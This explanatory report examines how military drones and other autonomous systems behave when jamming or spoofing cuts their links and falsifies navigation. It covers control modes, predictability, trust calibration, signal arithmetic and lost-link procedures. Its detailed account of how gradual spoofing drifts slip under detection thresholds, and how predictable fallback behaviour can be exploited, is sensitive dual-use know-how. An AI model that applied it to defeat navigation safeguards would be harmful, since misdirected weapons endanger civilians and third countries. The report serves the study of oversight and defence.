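# Predictable behaviour and operator trust in military AI under jamming, spoofing and lost communications

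## What does predictable behaviour mean for a military system that has lost contact?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) in drones, missiles, boats and ground vehicles to steer, recognise objects in camera or radar data and follow targets. Many of these machines depend on radio. A control link carries the operator's commands out and brings pictures and status reports back, while satellite navigation, such as GPS, supplies the machine's position. An enemy can interfere with both, and the machine must then carry on, wait, turn back or come down without instructions. In the simplest sense, its behaviour is predictable if the people who launched it knew beforehand which of these it would do.

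In a hypothetical flight, an operator sends an armed drone to find and attack an artillery gun in a marked area a few kilometres across. Halfway there, the control link drops because the enemy is jamming it with radio noise that keeps the receiver from picking up the signal. The drone continues by satellite navigation until its position readings begin to drift because of spoofing, in which a transmitter sends a false signal that the receiver accepts as real. The drone may now be outside the marked area while its computer places it inside. Its camera then picks up a long shape under a net, which the recognition software cannot clearly classify as a gun or farm machinery. The shape could also be a decoy, an object or signal made to pass for a target. Nobody can check the image because the link is down.

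Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, describes nearly the same sequence for a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it dives on a target. The navigation failure already happens over Europe. *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Lithuania accused Russia of using false satellite signals to push Ukrainian strike drones off course and into NATO airspace. One stray drone exploded at a Latvian oil depot on 7 May. Lithuania counted 36 spoofing transmitters that month, up from three at the start of 2025, and in November Militarnyi's *From the Baltic to the Black Sea* (2026) still described interference from Kaliningrad as bending the drones' flight paths. This kind of failure doesn't require AI, because an ordinary autopilot that is working correctly will still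 fly to the wrong place if it is given a false position.

In a degraded environment, links, navigation or sensors work only partly, intermittently or with delays. In a communications-denied environment, the system cannot exchange messages with its operator at all. The imaginary drone may move back and forth between the two within minutes. The difference matters in practice because a link that works for two seconds in every thirty may still carry an order to abort.

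### What the operator has handed over

How much a lost link matters depends on what the operator was using it for. *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), an International Committee of the Red Cross report on a meeting of technical experts, distinguishes three modes of control. Under direct control, which includes ordinary remote control, a person works the machine constantly, so a broken link leaves it with no operator. Under shared control, the machine may fly and navigate while a person makes the targeting decisions. Most armed drones have worked this way. If the link fails, such a drone can still fly, but nobody can authorise an attack. Under supervisory control, the machine does the whole task while a person watches and can step in.

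To supervise a machine, an operator needs continuous awareness of the situation, enough time to act, and a means of acting, which for a distant machine is a permanent link. Jamming removes both the awareness and the means, so having enough time no longer helps. The ICRC adds that a supervisor must be able to judge in advance when intervention will be necessary, which requires knowing how the machine will function and what surroundings it will meet. Engineers already supervise machines in space and deep under the sea despite long signal delays, but they do so in surroundings without an adversary.

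US policy instead classifies weapon systems by who selects the target. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, calls a weapon system autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets" (choose and attack them) without further operator input. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that this edition dropped the word "human" before "operator", though it still defines an operator as a person. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Operator-supervised weapons fall between the two, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), because they select targets themselves while a person can monitor and halt the attack.

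The drone over the marked area could belong to any of these classes. If the operator picked out the gun on a screen before the link dropped, and the software only had to follow it and dive, the drone was using semi-autonomous terminal guidance, which means steering itself over the last stretch to a chosen target. Losing contact does not change that class. If the operator marked only the area and left the software to find a gun, the weapon is autonomous. If the operator meant to watch and veto, the weapon was operator-supervised at launch, but once the link is lost it is autonomous in practice.

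The borders between these categories are less firm than the definitions suggest. Just Security's 2026 analysis, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, cites the Altius drones made by the US company Anduril. They can reportedly run a whole mission alone, but crews have operated them with a person making the final decision. What such a drone can do when jammed depends on how its builders implemented that decision. If the software blocks an attack until consent arrives, a jammed drone cannot fire, but if consent is only a procedure the crew follows, nothing on board enforces it. Oktenli uses the term "permission state" for the set of actions the software may carry out at a given moment without fresh human input.

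An operator's target selection can also become outdated. In a hypothetical example from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm at a particular tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The US definition doesn't make clear whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one, and with the link down, nobody can send it an answer.

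### Reliability, predictability, understandability and safety

Predictability is whether people can foresee what a system will do in a particular circumstance. People often call a machine predictable when they mean that it works well, but that is closer to reliability, which is how often a system does what it is for. The ICRC in effect treats reliability as a measure of how often the system fails. Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, reduce predictability to the question of what an AI system will do, and they count incorrect outcomes as well as correct ones. A failure can therefore be predictable, as *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) also points out. Understandability is whether people can say why the system acted as it did. Safety is whether its actions, failures included, keep harm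 to people and property within limits that its users have accepted.

A drone that turns for home as soon as it loses its link is highly predictable, but it is useless over a front where jamming is constant because it never reaches its destination.

For the opposite case, suppose two recognition programs each identify vehicles correctly on 90% of test flights, and one test flight in ten is over snow. Program A succeeds on every flight over bare ground and fails on every flight over snow. Program B fails on one flight in ten whatever the ground, and nobody has found out why. Overall reliability is the average of the success rates in each condition, weighted by that condition's share of the flights.

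- Program A: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9
- Program B: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9

A and B have the same average success rate, but a commander who has noticed that A fails over snow can keep it away from snow. With B, the commander knows that roughly ten flights in a hundred will go wrong but cannot predict which ones. A's reliability can still change with the conditions, falling to 0.5 if half its flights cross snow in winter, even though the software stays the same. Jamming and decoys can shift the mix of conditions in the same way, so a success rate measured in uncontested skies may be a poor guide to performance in contested ones.

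The ICRC further splits predictability into a narrow sense, knowing the process by which a system carries out its task, and a broad sense, knowing the outcome of using it. An anti-personnel landmine that goes off every time something above a certain weight presses on it is reliable and, in the narrow sense, predictable. But whoever lays it does not know who will step on it, or when. Similarly, some loitering munitions home in on radar signals by themselves. The user knows which type of signal triggers an attack, but not which radar will be hit, where, or whether civilians will be nearby.

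On this account, every autonomous weapon is somewhat unpredictable in the broad sense, because its surroundings trigger it. Machine learning, in which software derives its own rules from example data, can add unpredictability in the narrow sense, because even the process becomes hard to foresee. The ICRC wants states to limit such weapons, but its distinction is also useful to people who disagree with that aim. For example, it explains why commanders restrict the task, area, duration and type of surroundings, since these limits make the outcome easier to foresee even when the software stays the same. The limits also have to hold in flight. The imaginary drone was limited to a marked area, but that limit failed when spoofing gave the drone a false position.

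Understandability is also distinct from consistency and from how well people can foresee a system's effects. Anyone can understand how a landmine works, but that does not help them foresee its victims. A learned recognition program may behave consistently for years although nobody can explain its individual outputs. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) argues that users can never have complete confidence in how an opaque system like this will behave in a particular deployment. That seems right, but users cannot have complete confidence in simple, transparent weapons either. The better argument for understandability is that it helps people guess what a system will do in conditions where it has no track record, which a drone under attack may well face.

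### Predictable to whom, and where?

Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), studied predictability and understandability because diplomats were relying on the terms without agreeing what they meant. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020) starts from the premise that AI should do what people expect of it, and for intelligible reasons. The black box is a system whose inputs and outputs are known but whose internal process is hidden. The study examines what level of predictability and understandability a given use requires, and how to assure it. According to *Mystery Machines* (2020), UNIDIR's announcement of the study, it covers both qualities throughout the life of a military system.

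Its main finding, as summarised in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), is that predictability and understandability are neither static nor universally measurable. They depend on, among other things, the user's capacity to understand the system and the character of the environment. A crew that has flown the imaginary drone over open steppe for a year may foresee its behaviour well. The same drone with the same software is less predictable to a new crew flying it above a town. Nobody can therefore certify a weapon as predictable once and for all, only for a particular user and place.

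According to the summary, which cites the study, hidden interactions within or between systems can create feedback loops that no designer intended, and machine learning may make them more likely. For example, the drone's recognition software might give more weight to a gun-like shape in a place where scouts had reported guns. If a false position put the drone in that place, the software would raise the score of a harmless object, even though the camera, the software and the map were each working as designed.

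Holland Michel also says understandability matters after the mission, when investigators need to establish why the system behaved as it did, why the effects followed, and whether the people responsible had reasonably anticipated those effects. This is hard when a weapon has lost contact. A loitering munition that explodes on its target destroys any records it carried, and it can't send any back while the link is down.

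### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude that an operator can hold to any degree, with or without good grounds. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues, 2026) follows the engineers Lee and See in treating it as a belief that a system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something.

Reliance is what the operator does, such as launching the drone or leaving it on course while an order to return could still get through. Trust influences reliance but does not fully determine it. A crew under fire may launch a drone it does not trust because it has no alternative.

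Trust calibration is the match between how far an operator trusts a system and how reliable it is in the conditions at hand. Poor calibration leads to misuse when operators trust a system too much and disuse when they trust it too little. Beltrão and colleagues studied civilian face-recognition and payment systems, so their survey scores do not transfer to weapons. Their premise that people keep trust calibrated by watching how a system performs and revising their opinion does transfer, but an operator who has lost contact with a system cannot watch how it performs.

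### Errors with nobody to correct them

An operator with a working link can correct a drone that mistakes a harvester under a net for a target. Jamming prevents that correction, often where it is most needed, because defenders who jam the link also have every reason to spoof the drone's navigation and set out decoys. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists poor reliability in unfamiliar environments and the erosion of human oversight as separate risks of AI weapons, but under these conditions they occur together.

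Suppose, as an invented example, that a drone loses its link on one flight in five and makes a serious error on 5% of flights, with or without the link. If an operator with a link catches every error, uncorrected errors occur on 0.2 × 0.05, or 1%, of flights. Now suppose the interference that cuts the link also raises the error rate to 30% on the flights it affects. Uncorrected errors then occur on 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%, of flights, six times as many as before, although the link fails no more often.

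Holland Michel's later report, *Known Unknowns*, explains why the error rate should rise. According to UNIDIR's (2021) summary, an autonomous system needs data that are complete, relevant, accurate and consistent with the data used to develop it, and war interferes with all four. Holland Michel calls the resulting failure modes "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". "Unforeseeable" is a little strong. Nobody can list every failure in advance, but planners can foresee that position data will become unreliable or that an object will fit no category, and they can choose a response without knowing the cause.

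Even a connected operator can miss errors. The ICRC warns that supervisors place too much confidence in machines, lose track of what the machine is doing, or run out of time. Supervised air-defence systems have shot down friendly aircraft before anyone could switch them off. Losing the link matters less where the operator could not have stepped in anyway. It matters most on a slow flight like the imaginary one, where a person would have had a minute to study the picture.

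Some developers respond to lost contact by having the machine do more on its own. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes autonomy that takes over after a lost connection as a "fail-safe", because the mission can still succeed. The ICRC uses the same word for a mechanism that deactivates a system when it malfunctions or meets an unknown environment. A drone with the first kind of fail-safe may attack the shape beneath the net, while a drone with the second kind does not. An operator told only that the drone has a fail-safe cannot predict whether it might attack.

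## How do jamming and spoofing affect links and navigation?

A radio receiver can pick out a signal only if the signal is strong enough compared with everything else arriving on the same frequencies. Engineers express a jammer's effect as the jamming-to-signal ratio, which *A Robust UAV-Based Approach for Power-Modulated Jammer Localization Using DoA* (2024) defines as the jammer's power relative to the wanted signal's power at the receiver.

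In free space, with nothing in the way, a radio signal spreads out as it travels and its power falls with the square of the distance. At twice the distance, a receiver picks up a quarter of the power. If the operator and the jammer use equal antennas on the same frequencies, the ratio at the drone is:

(jammer's power ÷ operator's power) × (distance to operator ÷ distance to jammer)²

Suppose the operator of the imaginary drone transmits at 1 watt, and the enemy has put a 10-watt jammer beside the gun, 15 km from the operator. The drone flies straight from the operator to the jammer.

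- 10 km from the operator and 5 km from the jammer: 10 × (10 ÷ 5)² = 40, or 16 decibels (dB)
- 14 km from the operator and 1 km from the jammer: 10 × (14 ÷ 1)² = 1,960, or about 33 dB

Every 10 decibels (dB) means a factor of ten. Over those four kilometres the ratio rises 49-fold even though neither transmitter changes, which is why links tend to fail near the target. A link that works up to a ratio of 100 fails 3.6 km from the jammer. Switching to a 10-watt transmitter keeps the link until 1.4 km from the jammer, but the operator still loses it before the drone arrives.

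The two directions of the link can fail separately, because the drone receives the commands while the operator's antenna, 15 km from the jammer, receives the pictures. If the drone also transmits with 1 watt, the ratio at the operator's end is only 10 × (14 ÷ 15)², or about 9, when the drone has 1 km to go. The operator might still see the shape under the net but be unable to call off the attack. But video needs a cleaner signal than short commands, so the picture may fail too.

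Signals over real terrain depart from the square law. *Communication Channel Modelling of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2026), a thesis on drone radio links, lists reflection, diffraction, scattering and absorption among the causes, and stresses the importance of a clear line of sight between the two ends. Engineers often replace the square with an exponent estimated from measurements. With an exponent of 3 on both paths, the ratio at 14 km becomes 10 × 14³, or 27,440 (44 dB). A drone that descends towards a target may also drop below the operator's horizon while remaining in the jammer's line of sight. A hill in front of the jammer can weaken the jamming instead.

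A jammer's effect depends on the form of its signal as well as its power. A jammer that sweeps across a band lets some data through, so it may only degrade a link that steady noise would cut. *UAV Traffic Management* (2022), a survey of drone communication security, describes tests by Pärlin, Alam and Le Moullec of a jammer matched to the drone's remote-control protocol. At equal power, it worked at 2.4 times the distance of a sweeping jammer against one control system and 5.7 times against another. Because received power falls with the square of distance, a sweeping jammer would need about 6 and 32 times the power to reach the same distances. A link that survived one jammer in a trial may therefore fail against a weaker jammer of another type.

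### Switching to a second link

One defence is to keep a backup link ready. Barajas, Jeardoe and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient Control Loops in Autonomous Vehicles Under Adversarial Jamming*, tested this on a small wheeled robot that took its commands over Wi-Fi. The robot drove two laps of a one-metre square. Eight seconds into the first lap, a transmitter two to four metres away jammed its channel for five seconds.

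The robot first had a single radio and an alarm that went off at a fixed power level. It had to leave the jammed Wi-Fi band and log in on another, a process called re-association, and took 6.0 seconds on average to recover. The jamming was shorter than that, so waiting might have worked as well. Replacing the fixed level with a classifier trained on recordings of normal and jammed traffic cut recovery to 2.5 seconds. The researchers then added a second radio and kept each one logged in on its own band, so the software only had to redirect traffic. This cut recovery to 141 milliseconds.

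The robot also stayed closer to its path with the standby radio. Across 15 runs, its root-mean-square error, an average that gives extra weight to large deviations, was 2.84 cm with the classifier and re-association and 0.60 cm with the standby radio, a reduction of 78.9%. The paper adds that the worst lap with the standby radio beat the best lap with re-association, but its own figures show a larger error for the standby lap (0.88 cm) than for the re-association lap (0.70 cm).

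The 141-millisecond recovery time with the standby radio is measured from the alarm, when the robot had already been without a usable link for some time. Barajas and colleagues report a detection delay of about 0.6 seconds for the fixed-level alarm but do not report one for the classifier. If the classifier took equally long, the whole outage lasted about 0.7 seconds with the standby radio and 3.1 seconds without it. The standby radio would then have shortened the outage about fourfold, compared with eighteenfold if only recovery times are counted.

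The experiment covered one robot and one kind of jammer, a steady tone on one band at a time. Barajas and colleagues acknowledge that a jammer that follows the link from band to band could defeat the switch. A jammer that covers both bands could also defeat it. If the 10-watt jammer in the earlier example split its power equally between two bands, the ratio 1 km away would still be 980 (30 dB) on each. A standby radio looks most useful against interference that is narrow, brief or far away, and much less useful over the last kilometre.

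### Why false positions are worse than missing ones

A GPS receiver works out its position by timing signals from at least four satellites about 20,000 km up. A jammer 10 km away is some 2,000 times closer, so by the inverse-square law its signal would arrive about four million times stronger if both transmitted at the same power. Receivers offset part of this difference by searching for a known signal pattern, but even a modest jammer can block GPS reception over a wide area.

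When jamming blocks the GPS signal, the receiver stops reporting a position. Software can detect the gap and switch to another navigation method, and flight planners can know in advance that it will. Under spoofing, the receiver keeps reporting a position and appears to work normally, so nothing on board detects that the position is wrong. According to *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection with Variable Antenna Orientations* (2025), aircraft flight computers typically put GPS first and fall back on inertial and ground-based radio aids when it is unavailable. A false GPS signal still counts as available, so it does not trigger the switch.

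A second GPS unit doesn't help, because it receives the same false signal. Bhatti and Humphreys point out in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals* that engineers built the usual backups for breakdowns and obvious outages, and that "fraud is different from faults". Once a drone has a false position, its commander can no longer rely on the limit to a marked area to know where it will attack.

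Military GPS signals are encrypted and unpredictable by design, so they are harder to imitate than civil signals, which are unencrypted and follow a published format. An enemy can jam both military and civil signals.

### A disputed capture and two open demonstrations

In December 2011 Iran displayed a largely intact RQ-170 Sentinel, a US stealth surveillance drone. An unnamed Iranian engineer told The Christian Science Monitor (*Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*) that Iranian specialists had jammed the drone's control links, which forced it onto autopilot, and then fed it false GPS positions so that it landed in Iran as if at its base in Afghanistan. The engineer said the drone's underside was damaged because the altitudes of the two places differed by a few metres.

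US officials blamed a malfunction. Jack Goldsmith, writing for Lawfare, doubted the Iranian story and cited an unnamed US official who called it "ludicrous". WIRED's *Iran's Alleged Drone Hack* (2011) judged the feat far harder than Iran had suggested, though not implausible. The drone should have been using encrypted military signals, and American aeronautical engineers argued that it steered mainly by inertial navigation anyway. Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012), in *Drone Hack*, called Iran's claims "highly questionable", but they also mentioned a conjecture that could make the claims more plausible: the drone might have been programmed to accept civil GPS once jamming blocked the military signals.

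The public evidence doesn't settle the matter, but the alleged method would have exploited predictable behaviour. An enemy who knows that a drone flies home when its link fails can jam the link and then fake the location of home.

On 19 June 2012, Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin tested whether someone could take over a drone by spoofing its GPS. At White Sands Missile Range, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security, they directed false civil GPS signals at the university's own Hornet Mini, an unmodified drone about five feet long, as it hovered about 60 feet up and 620 metres from the transmitter. The false signals indicated that the drone was rising, so its flight controller made it descend. A safety pilot stood by to keep it from drifting out of control. UT Austin's *Todd Humphreys' Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing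 of UAV* calls this the first known unequivocal demonstration that a drone can be commandeered by GPS spoofing.

The Hornet Mini had a partial safeguard, as it ignored the height that GPS reported and relied on an altimeter. But its software still used GPS vertical speed to predict its height between altimeter readings, so the false signals still affected its height estimate. To make a sensor independent of GPS, builders therefore have to trace every use of GPS data in the software, including indirect ones.

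The researchers achieved only short-term control. Shepard and colleagues wrote that a spoofer can easily make such a drone crash, but must know its true position to within metres at every moment to steer it precisely. They also thought a spoofer was far harder to develop than a jammer. Despite this difficulty, spoofing is not rare, as Lithuania's count of transmitters shows.

In June 2013 the Texas team took its equipment aboard the White Rose of Drachs, a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean. According to UT Austin, the team wanted to learn how hard spoofing is at sea and how easily it could be detected with the bridge instruments. The false signals made the yacht appear to drift sideways, as if in a current. The captain steered to correct the drift, and each correction took the yacht further off course. The display showed the yacht staying within 200 metres of its planned track while it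 was actually moving hundreds of metres away. Having a human at the controls made no difference, because the captain and the autopilot were correcting the same false error.

### Interference in 2025 and 2026

Airliners now provide much of the public evidence on satellite interference. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, estimated 59 losses of GPS per 1,000 flights in 2025, up from 31 in 2022, according to The Hitavada's *Rising GPS interference incidents a concern* (2025). From 2023 to 2025, reported jamming rose by 67% and reported spoofing by 193%, according to IATA figures in AviationPros' *IATA Safety Report Highlights Airport Infrastructure And Ground Handling Risks*. RTÉ reported that more than 700 flights over the Gulf had encountered suspected spoofing by March 2026.

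Interference has also reached busy airports far from any front. On 9 November 2026, dozens of aircraft near Amsterdam's Schiphol lost GPS for about 20 minutes. Gore-Langton (2026), relying on the newspaper NRC, reports in *Dozens of planes lose GPS near Schiphol in jamming attack* that the jamming probably came from the North Sea, where a Russian arms convoy was sailing. In *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves*, Katola (2026) describes a Finnair flight that had to break off its approach to Kuopio in Finland and climb again, but landed on time after the crew changed runway and direction. In July, the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA (2026), had added standard wording for pilots and controllers to its bulletin on interference.

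These figures show that interference is common and growing, but they are only a rough guide to what a military drone will face. Airliners fly high, in view of transmitters hundreds of kilometres away, while a small drone flies low and may pass close to one. Counts of GPS losses also miss spoofing too subtle for the receiver to report a loss. The Finnair crew could choose another approach with help from controllers, whereas a drone without a link has only the alternatives its builders installed.

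### Navigating without satellites

Most drones carry inertial sensors. Accelerometers measure changes in speed, gyroscopes measure turns, and software adds these up from a known starting point to calculate a position. The method needs no outside signal, so an enemy cannot jam it by radio. Its weakness is that errors accumulate. If an accelerometer has a constant bias *a*, the position error after time *t* is ½*at*². For a bias of 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of the pull of gravity:

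- after 60 seconds: ½ × 0.01 × 60² = 18 metres
- after 300 seconds: ½ × 0.01 × 300² = 450 metres

Five times the duration gives 25 times the error. If the software fails to correct a tilt, part of gravity registers as sideways acceleration and causes the same error. A tilt of 0.06 degrees is enough to produce this bias.

At 100 km/h the imaginary drone covers about 8 km in those 300 seconds. An error of 450 metres would matter little in the middle of a marked area a few kilometres across, but near the edge it could put the drone outside. Planners can estimate beforehand how the error will grow, so they can set a time after which the drone must no longer rely on its calculated position. They cannot do this for a spoofed position, because the enemy chooses how large the error is.

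Estimating the error helps only if someone knows the system has switched methods. In June 1995 the GPS antenna cable came loose on the cruise ship Royal Majesty, and the GPS unit switched to dead reckoning, which calculates position from heading and speed alone. According to Bhatti and Humphreys, neither the crew nor the autopilot detected the change. The ship drifted 31 km off its track and ran aground near Nantucket, even though a lookout had sighted blue and white water ahead. Shipbuilders later made the loss of satellite signals more obvious on the bridge, which works against jamming but not spoofing.

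A drone can stop inertial errors from growing by comparing what its camera sees with stored aerial or satellite images. The software looks for features such as road junctions, field boundaries and the corners of buildings, finds where they best match the stored images, and corrects the drone's estimated position. Some underwater vehicles do something similar with sonar and maps of the seabed. Bhatti and Humphreys cite results suggesting that seabed maps with a resolution of 20 metres may allow positioning to about 10 metres, but only where the terrain varies enough.

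Cameras have the same limitation. Open water has no fixed features, and snow can cover the ones on the map. An ordinary camera picks up little in darkness, and an infrared image may look quite unlike a daytime photograph. War also changes the ground. Shelling destroys buildings, fires blacken fields and flooding moves shorelines, so an image from last year may no longer match.

If the software finds no match, it can report the failure, much as a jammed receiver does. A wrong match is more dangerous because, like spoofing, it gives a false position that appears reliable. Wrong matches are more likely over repetitive ground, such as rows of similar fields, and after a long stretch without a fix. As that stretch grows from 60 to 300 seconds, the inertial error in the example grows 25-fold, so the area the software must search grows 625-fold and includes many more places that might look alike.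 The method works best with frequent corrections and can be hard to restart after a long flight over a lake.

### Checking one sensor against another

A drone with several sources of position data can detect spoofing by comparing them. Its software predicts the next position from the inertial sensors and calculates the residual, which is the difference between that prediction and the position the satellite receiver reports. Both sources contain some error, so the residual is rarely zero. The software also calculates the expected spread, which is the typical size of the residual when nothing is wrong, and raises an alarm when the residual exceeds some multiple of that spread.

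Designers set the alarm threshold according to how many false alarms they can accept. In Bhatti and Humphreys' ship detector, the chance of a false alarm at each test equals the time between tests divided by the average time between false alarms. If the detector tests every 250 seconds and designers accept an average of one false alarm a month, that chance is about 1 in 10,000. For errors that follow a bell curve in two dimensions, the threshold is then about 4.3 times the expected spread.

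Software can easily detect a sudden jump in position. If readings normally fall within a spread of about 10 metres around the predicted position, a false jump of 200 metres produces a difference 20 times as large. If the false position instead moves away at 0.5 metres per second and the software tests it every 10 seconds, the difference is only 5 metres, half the expected spread. If the software accepts that reading and predicts the next position from it, the next difference is also about 5 metres. After 400 seconds the position is 200 metres wrong, but no difference has come near the threshold for rejecting a reading.

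Comparing over longer periods helps only up to a point, because the prediction also gets worse with time. Suppose the receiver error is 10 metres, the inertial bias is a typical 0.01 m/s², and the software knows the starting speed exactly. The false drift of 0.5 metres per second is then easiest to detect after about 45 seconds, when it reaches 1.6 times the expected spread. After that, the growing inertial error makes it harder to detect. A drift ten times as fast would reach 16 times the spread and set off the alarm. Better inertial sensors would catch slower drifts but cost more.

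The yacht experiment showed the same pattern. Bhatti and Humphreys later ran their detector on the ship's logged data. At a false drift of 0.5 metres per second, it raised no alarm before the ship was 200 metres off track. At 2 metres per second, it caught the drift before the error reached 700 metres in four of five runs, which differed only in the timing of the tests. The detector missed the slow drift because it resembled an ocean current. In calculations for a similar detector, the worst-case attack went undetected more than nine times in ten when the ship had to stay within 400 metres of its track, but hardly ever when it had 7 km to spare.

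Aircraft have some advantages over ships in detecting spoofing. *Carrier-phase and IMU based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Ground Vehicles* (2022) notes that gusts and turbulence cause movements that an aircraft's inertial sensors register at once and a spoofer struggles to reproduce. Even so, one earlier inertial check that the paper describes took 15 seconds to detect a "fairly obvious" false drift of 5 metres per second, by which time the position was 75 metres out.

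Other independent sources can also help detect spoofing. *Probabilistic detection of GNSS spoofing using opportunistic information* (2023) combines inertial sensors with positions from Wi-Fi and mobile networks, and reports that the method can also detect gradual deviation. Its tests were simulations on recorded data, and a drone over a front line may have few working networks to compare with. The method in the 2025 paper on antenna orientation checks signal strengths instead of positions, testing whether they follow the geometry that real satellites would produce.

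Harmless conditions can look like an attack. *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (2026), a survey of countermeasures for phones, found that residuals also rise where signals are weak or bounce off surroundings. A drone flying low among buildings would meet both conditions. If the alarm threshold is low, the drone will sometimes discard a good satellite position and rely on an inertial one that is getting worse, but if it is high, the drone will follow a spoofer who shifts the position gradually. An alarm also doesn't identify the faulty source. When the satellite and inertial positions disagree by 200 metres, either could be wrong, and a camera match can show which only if the ground below has recognisable features.

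## What should a system do when its link fails?

A drone's lost-link behaviour is what its builders and crew have set it to do when it loses contact. Drones typically fly back to base, but *UAS Contingency Management* (Fern, Rorie and Shively) reports that procedures varied substantially between aircraft and missions. In US civil airspace, operators agreed their procedures case by case with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

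No single behaviour is safe in every situation. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, points out that even stopping can be hazardous if a robot is balancing or bearing a load. A fixed-wing drone can't stop in mid-air, and a boat that stops in a shipping lane obstructs other vessels.

### Six possible behaviours

A drone holds position by circling or hovering, and a boat by idling or keeping station. This works if the interruption is short and the machine has fuel to spare. The machine also needs some source of position, or wind and current will carry it away. The people most at risk are those sharing the same air or water. An enemy can keep jamming until the battery runs down, or shoot at a drone flying in predictable circles.

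Returning home works only if the drone has the correct position for both itself and its home. The Iranian engineer's disputed account of the RQ-170 capture describes an attack on this position data. A returning drone endangers aircraft along its route and may lead the enemy to the crew that launched it. A jammer can also protect a target by sending home every drone that comes near, without shooting any down.

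Landing is safe only if the ground below is clear and in friendly hands. Otherwise, the drone may hit someone, or the enemy may capture it and whatever it has recorded. An enemy who knows that a drone lands when jammed can also choose where to jam it.

A machine can also carry on without using force. It follows its route and records its surroundings, and it may regain the link once it has passed the jammer. This requires working navigation and software that blocks any attack. If the machine's position is wrong, it could endanger anyone in its path. Spoofing could also take a drone across a border, as Lithuania says happened to Ukrainian drones in 2026.

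Letting a system finish an attack already ordered means assuming that the operator's choice will still be right at impact. In the earlier example, with a 10-watt transmitter, the drone lost its link 1.4 km from the jammer. At 100 km/h it needs another 50 seconds to get there. With the 1-watt transmitter, the link failed at 3.6 km, and the drone needs 130 seconds. In that time, an ambulance could pull up beside the gun and nobody could call the drone off, or the enemy could drive the gun away and leave a decoy.

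A drone that searches for new targets after losing its link relies on its recognition software alone to tell a gun from a harvester. This endangers everyone in the search area, including friendly troops, and an enemy can exploit it with decoys or by spoofing the drone into searching the wrong place. US policy prohibits such searches by semi-autonomous weapons that have lost contact.

| Behaviour | Reconnaissance drone | Loitering munition | Unmanned boat |
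|---|---|---|---|
| Hold position | Suits a brief dropout; the battery sets the limit | Circling is normal, but with a live warhead above whoever is below | Easy in calm, open water; dangerous in a convoy or channel |
| Return | Saves the aircraft and its recordings | Brings a warhead back towards the crew; some models cannot land safely | Often has the fuel, but must get through harbour traffic unaided |
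| Land, ditch or shut down | The enemy may capture the camera and recordings | Leaves a warhead that may explode or lie unexploded | Drifts until someone tows it, possibly the enemy |
| Carry on without force | Often the most useful choice, since pictures keep their value if it gets home | Gains time to regain the link, but the warhead still has to end up somewhere | Can continue a patrol if it avoids other ships by itself |
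| Finish an ordered attack | Does not apply if unarmed | Easiest to justify in the last seconds against a fixed target | A slower approach gives the target and bystanders longer to move |
| Search for new targets | Can look and record, but not attack | Most dangerous near civilians or friendly troops | Must tell warships from fishing boats and merchant ships |

If a weapon holds, returns or lands when its link fails, the jammer has succeeded in stopping the attack. This is the main military argument for letting the weapon continue. The argument is strong when an operator has chosen a fixed target seconds before the link drops, but much weaker when the weapon would have to start a new search for a target that no operator has seen.

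### Setting the choice before launch

*RQ-7B Adverse Procedures*, an undated set of instructions for the Shadow, a US military surveillance drone, shows how a crew can combine several behaviours in one plan. When the link drops, the Shadow waits 15 seconds, then flies straight to a "Lost-Link Holding and Ditch Point". It circles there at 2,000 feet above the ground, or lower if its mission altitude was lower. If the link has not returned after an hour, the drone cuts its engine and opens a parachute. It must stay inside its assigned airspace throughout, and the crew enters the procedure into the flight plan before launch.

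If a link works for two seconds in every thirty, a 15-second timer would run out during each 28-second gap. A 60-second timer would not, but after a complete loss the imaginary drone would travel 1.7 km before it reacted. Designers also have to decide whether two seconds of contact should be enough to restore the drone's permissions.

Fern and colleagues tested how much such choices matter to air traffic controllers. Twelve retired controllers managed a busy simulated sector near Los Angeles with one Predator-like drone in it. When the drone lost its link, it turned back after one minute, turned back after eight, or stayed on its planned route. At its cruising speed of 110 knots, it would cover about 3.4 km in one minute and 27 km in eight. The controllers let aircraft get too close slightly more often when the drone turned back after one minute, but neither this difference nor the differences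 in workload were statistically significant.

That is mildly reassuring, although twelve people are too few to reveal a small effect. The drone's operator also told the controllers by voice about the emergency. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a drone whose operator cannot warn anyone, or about ten drones turning round together.

A boundary on where the machine may go or attack has to allow for errors in its position. Suppose the imaginary drone's marked area is a square 4 km across, and the drone switches to inertial navigation as it enters. With the sensor bias used earlier, planners could keep it inside by shrinking the square on every side by the expected position error:

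- after 60 seconds: error 18 metres, 98% of the area left
- after 300 seconds: error 450 metres, 60% left
- after 600 seconds: error 1,800 metres, 1% left

Half a minute later, nothing is left of the square, so the boundary also acts as a time limit. Spoofing still defeats the boundary, because the software calculates that its error is small and leaves the square at nearly full size.

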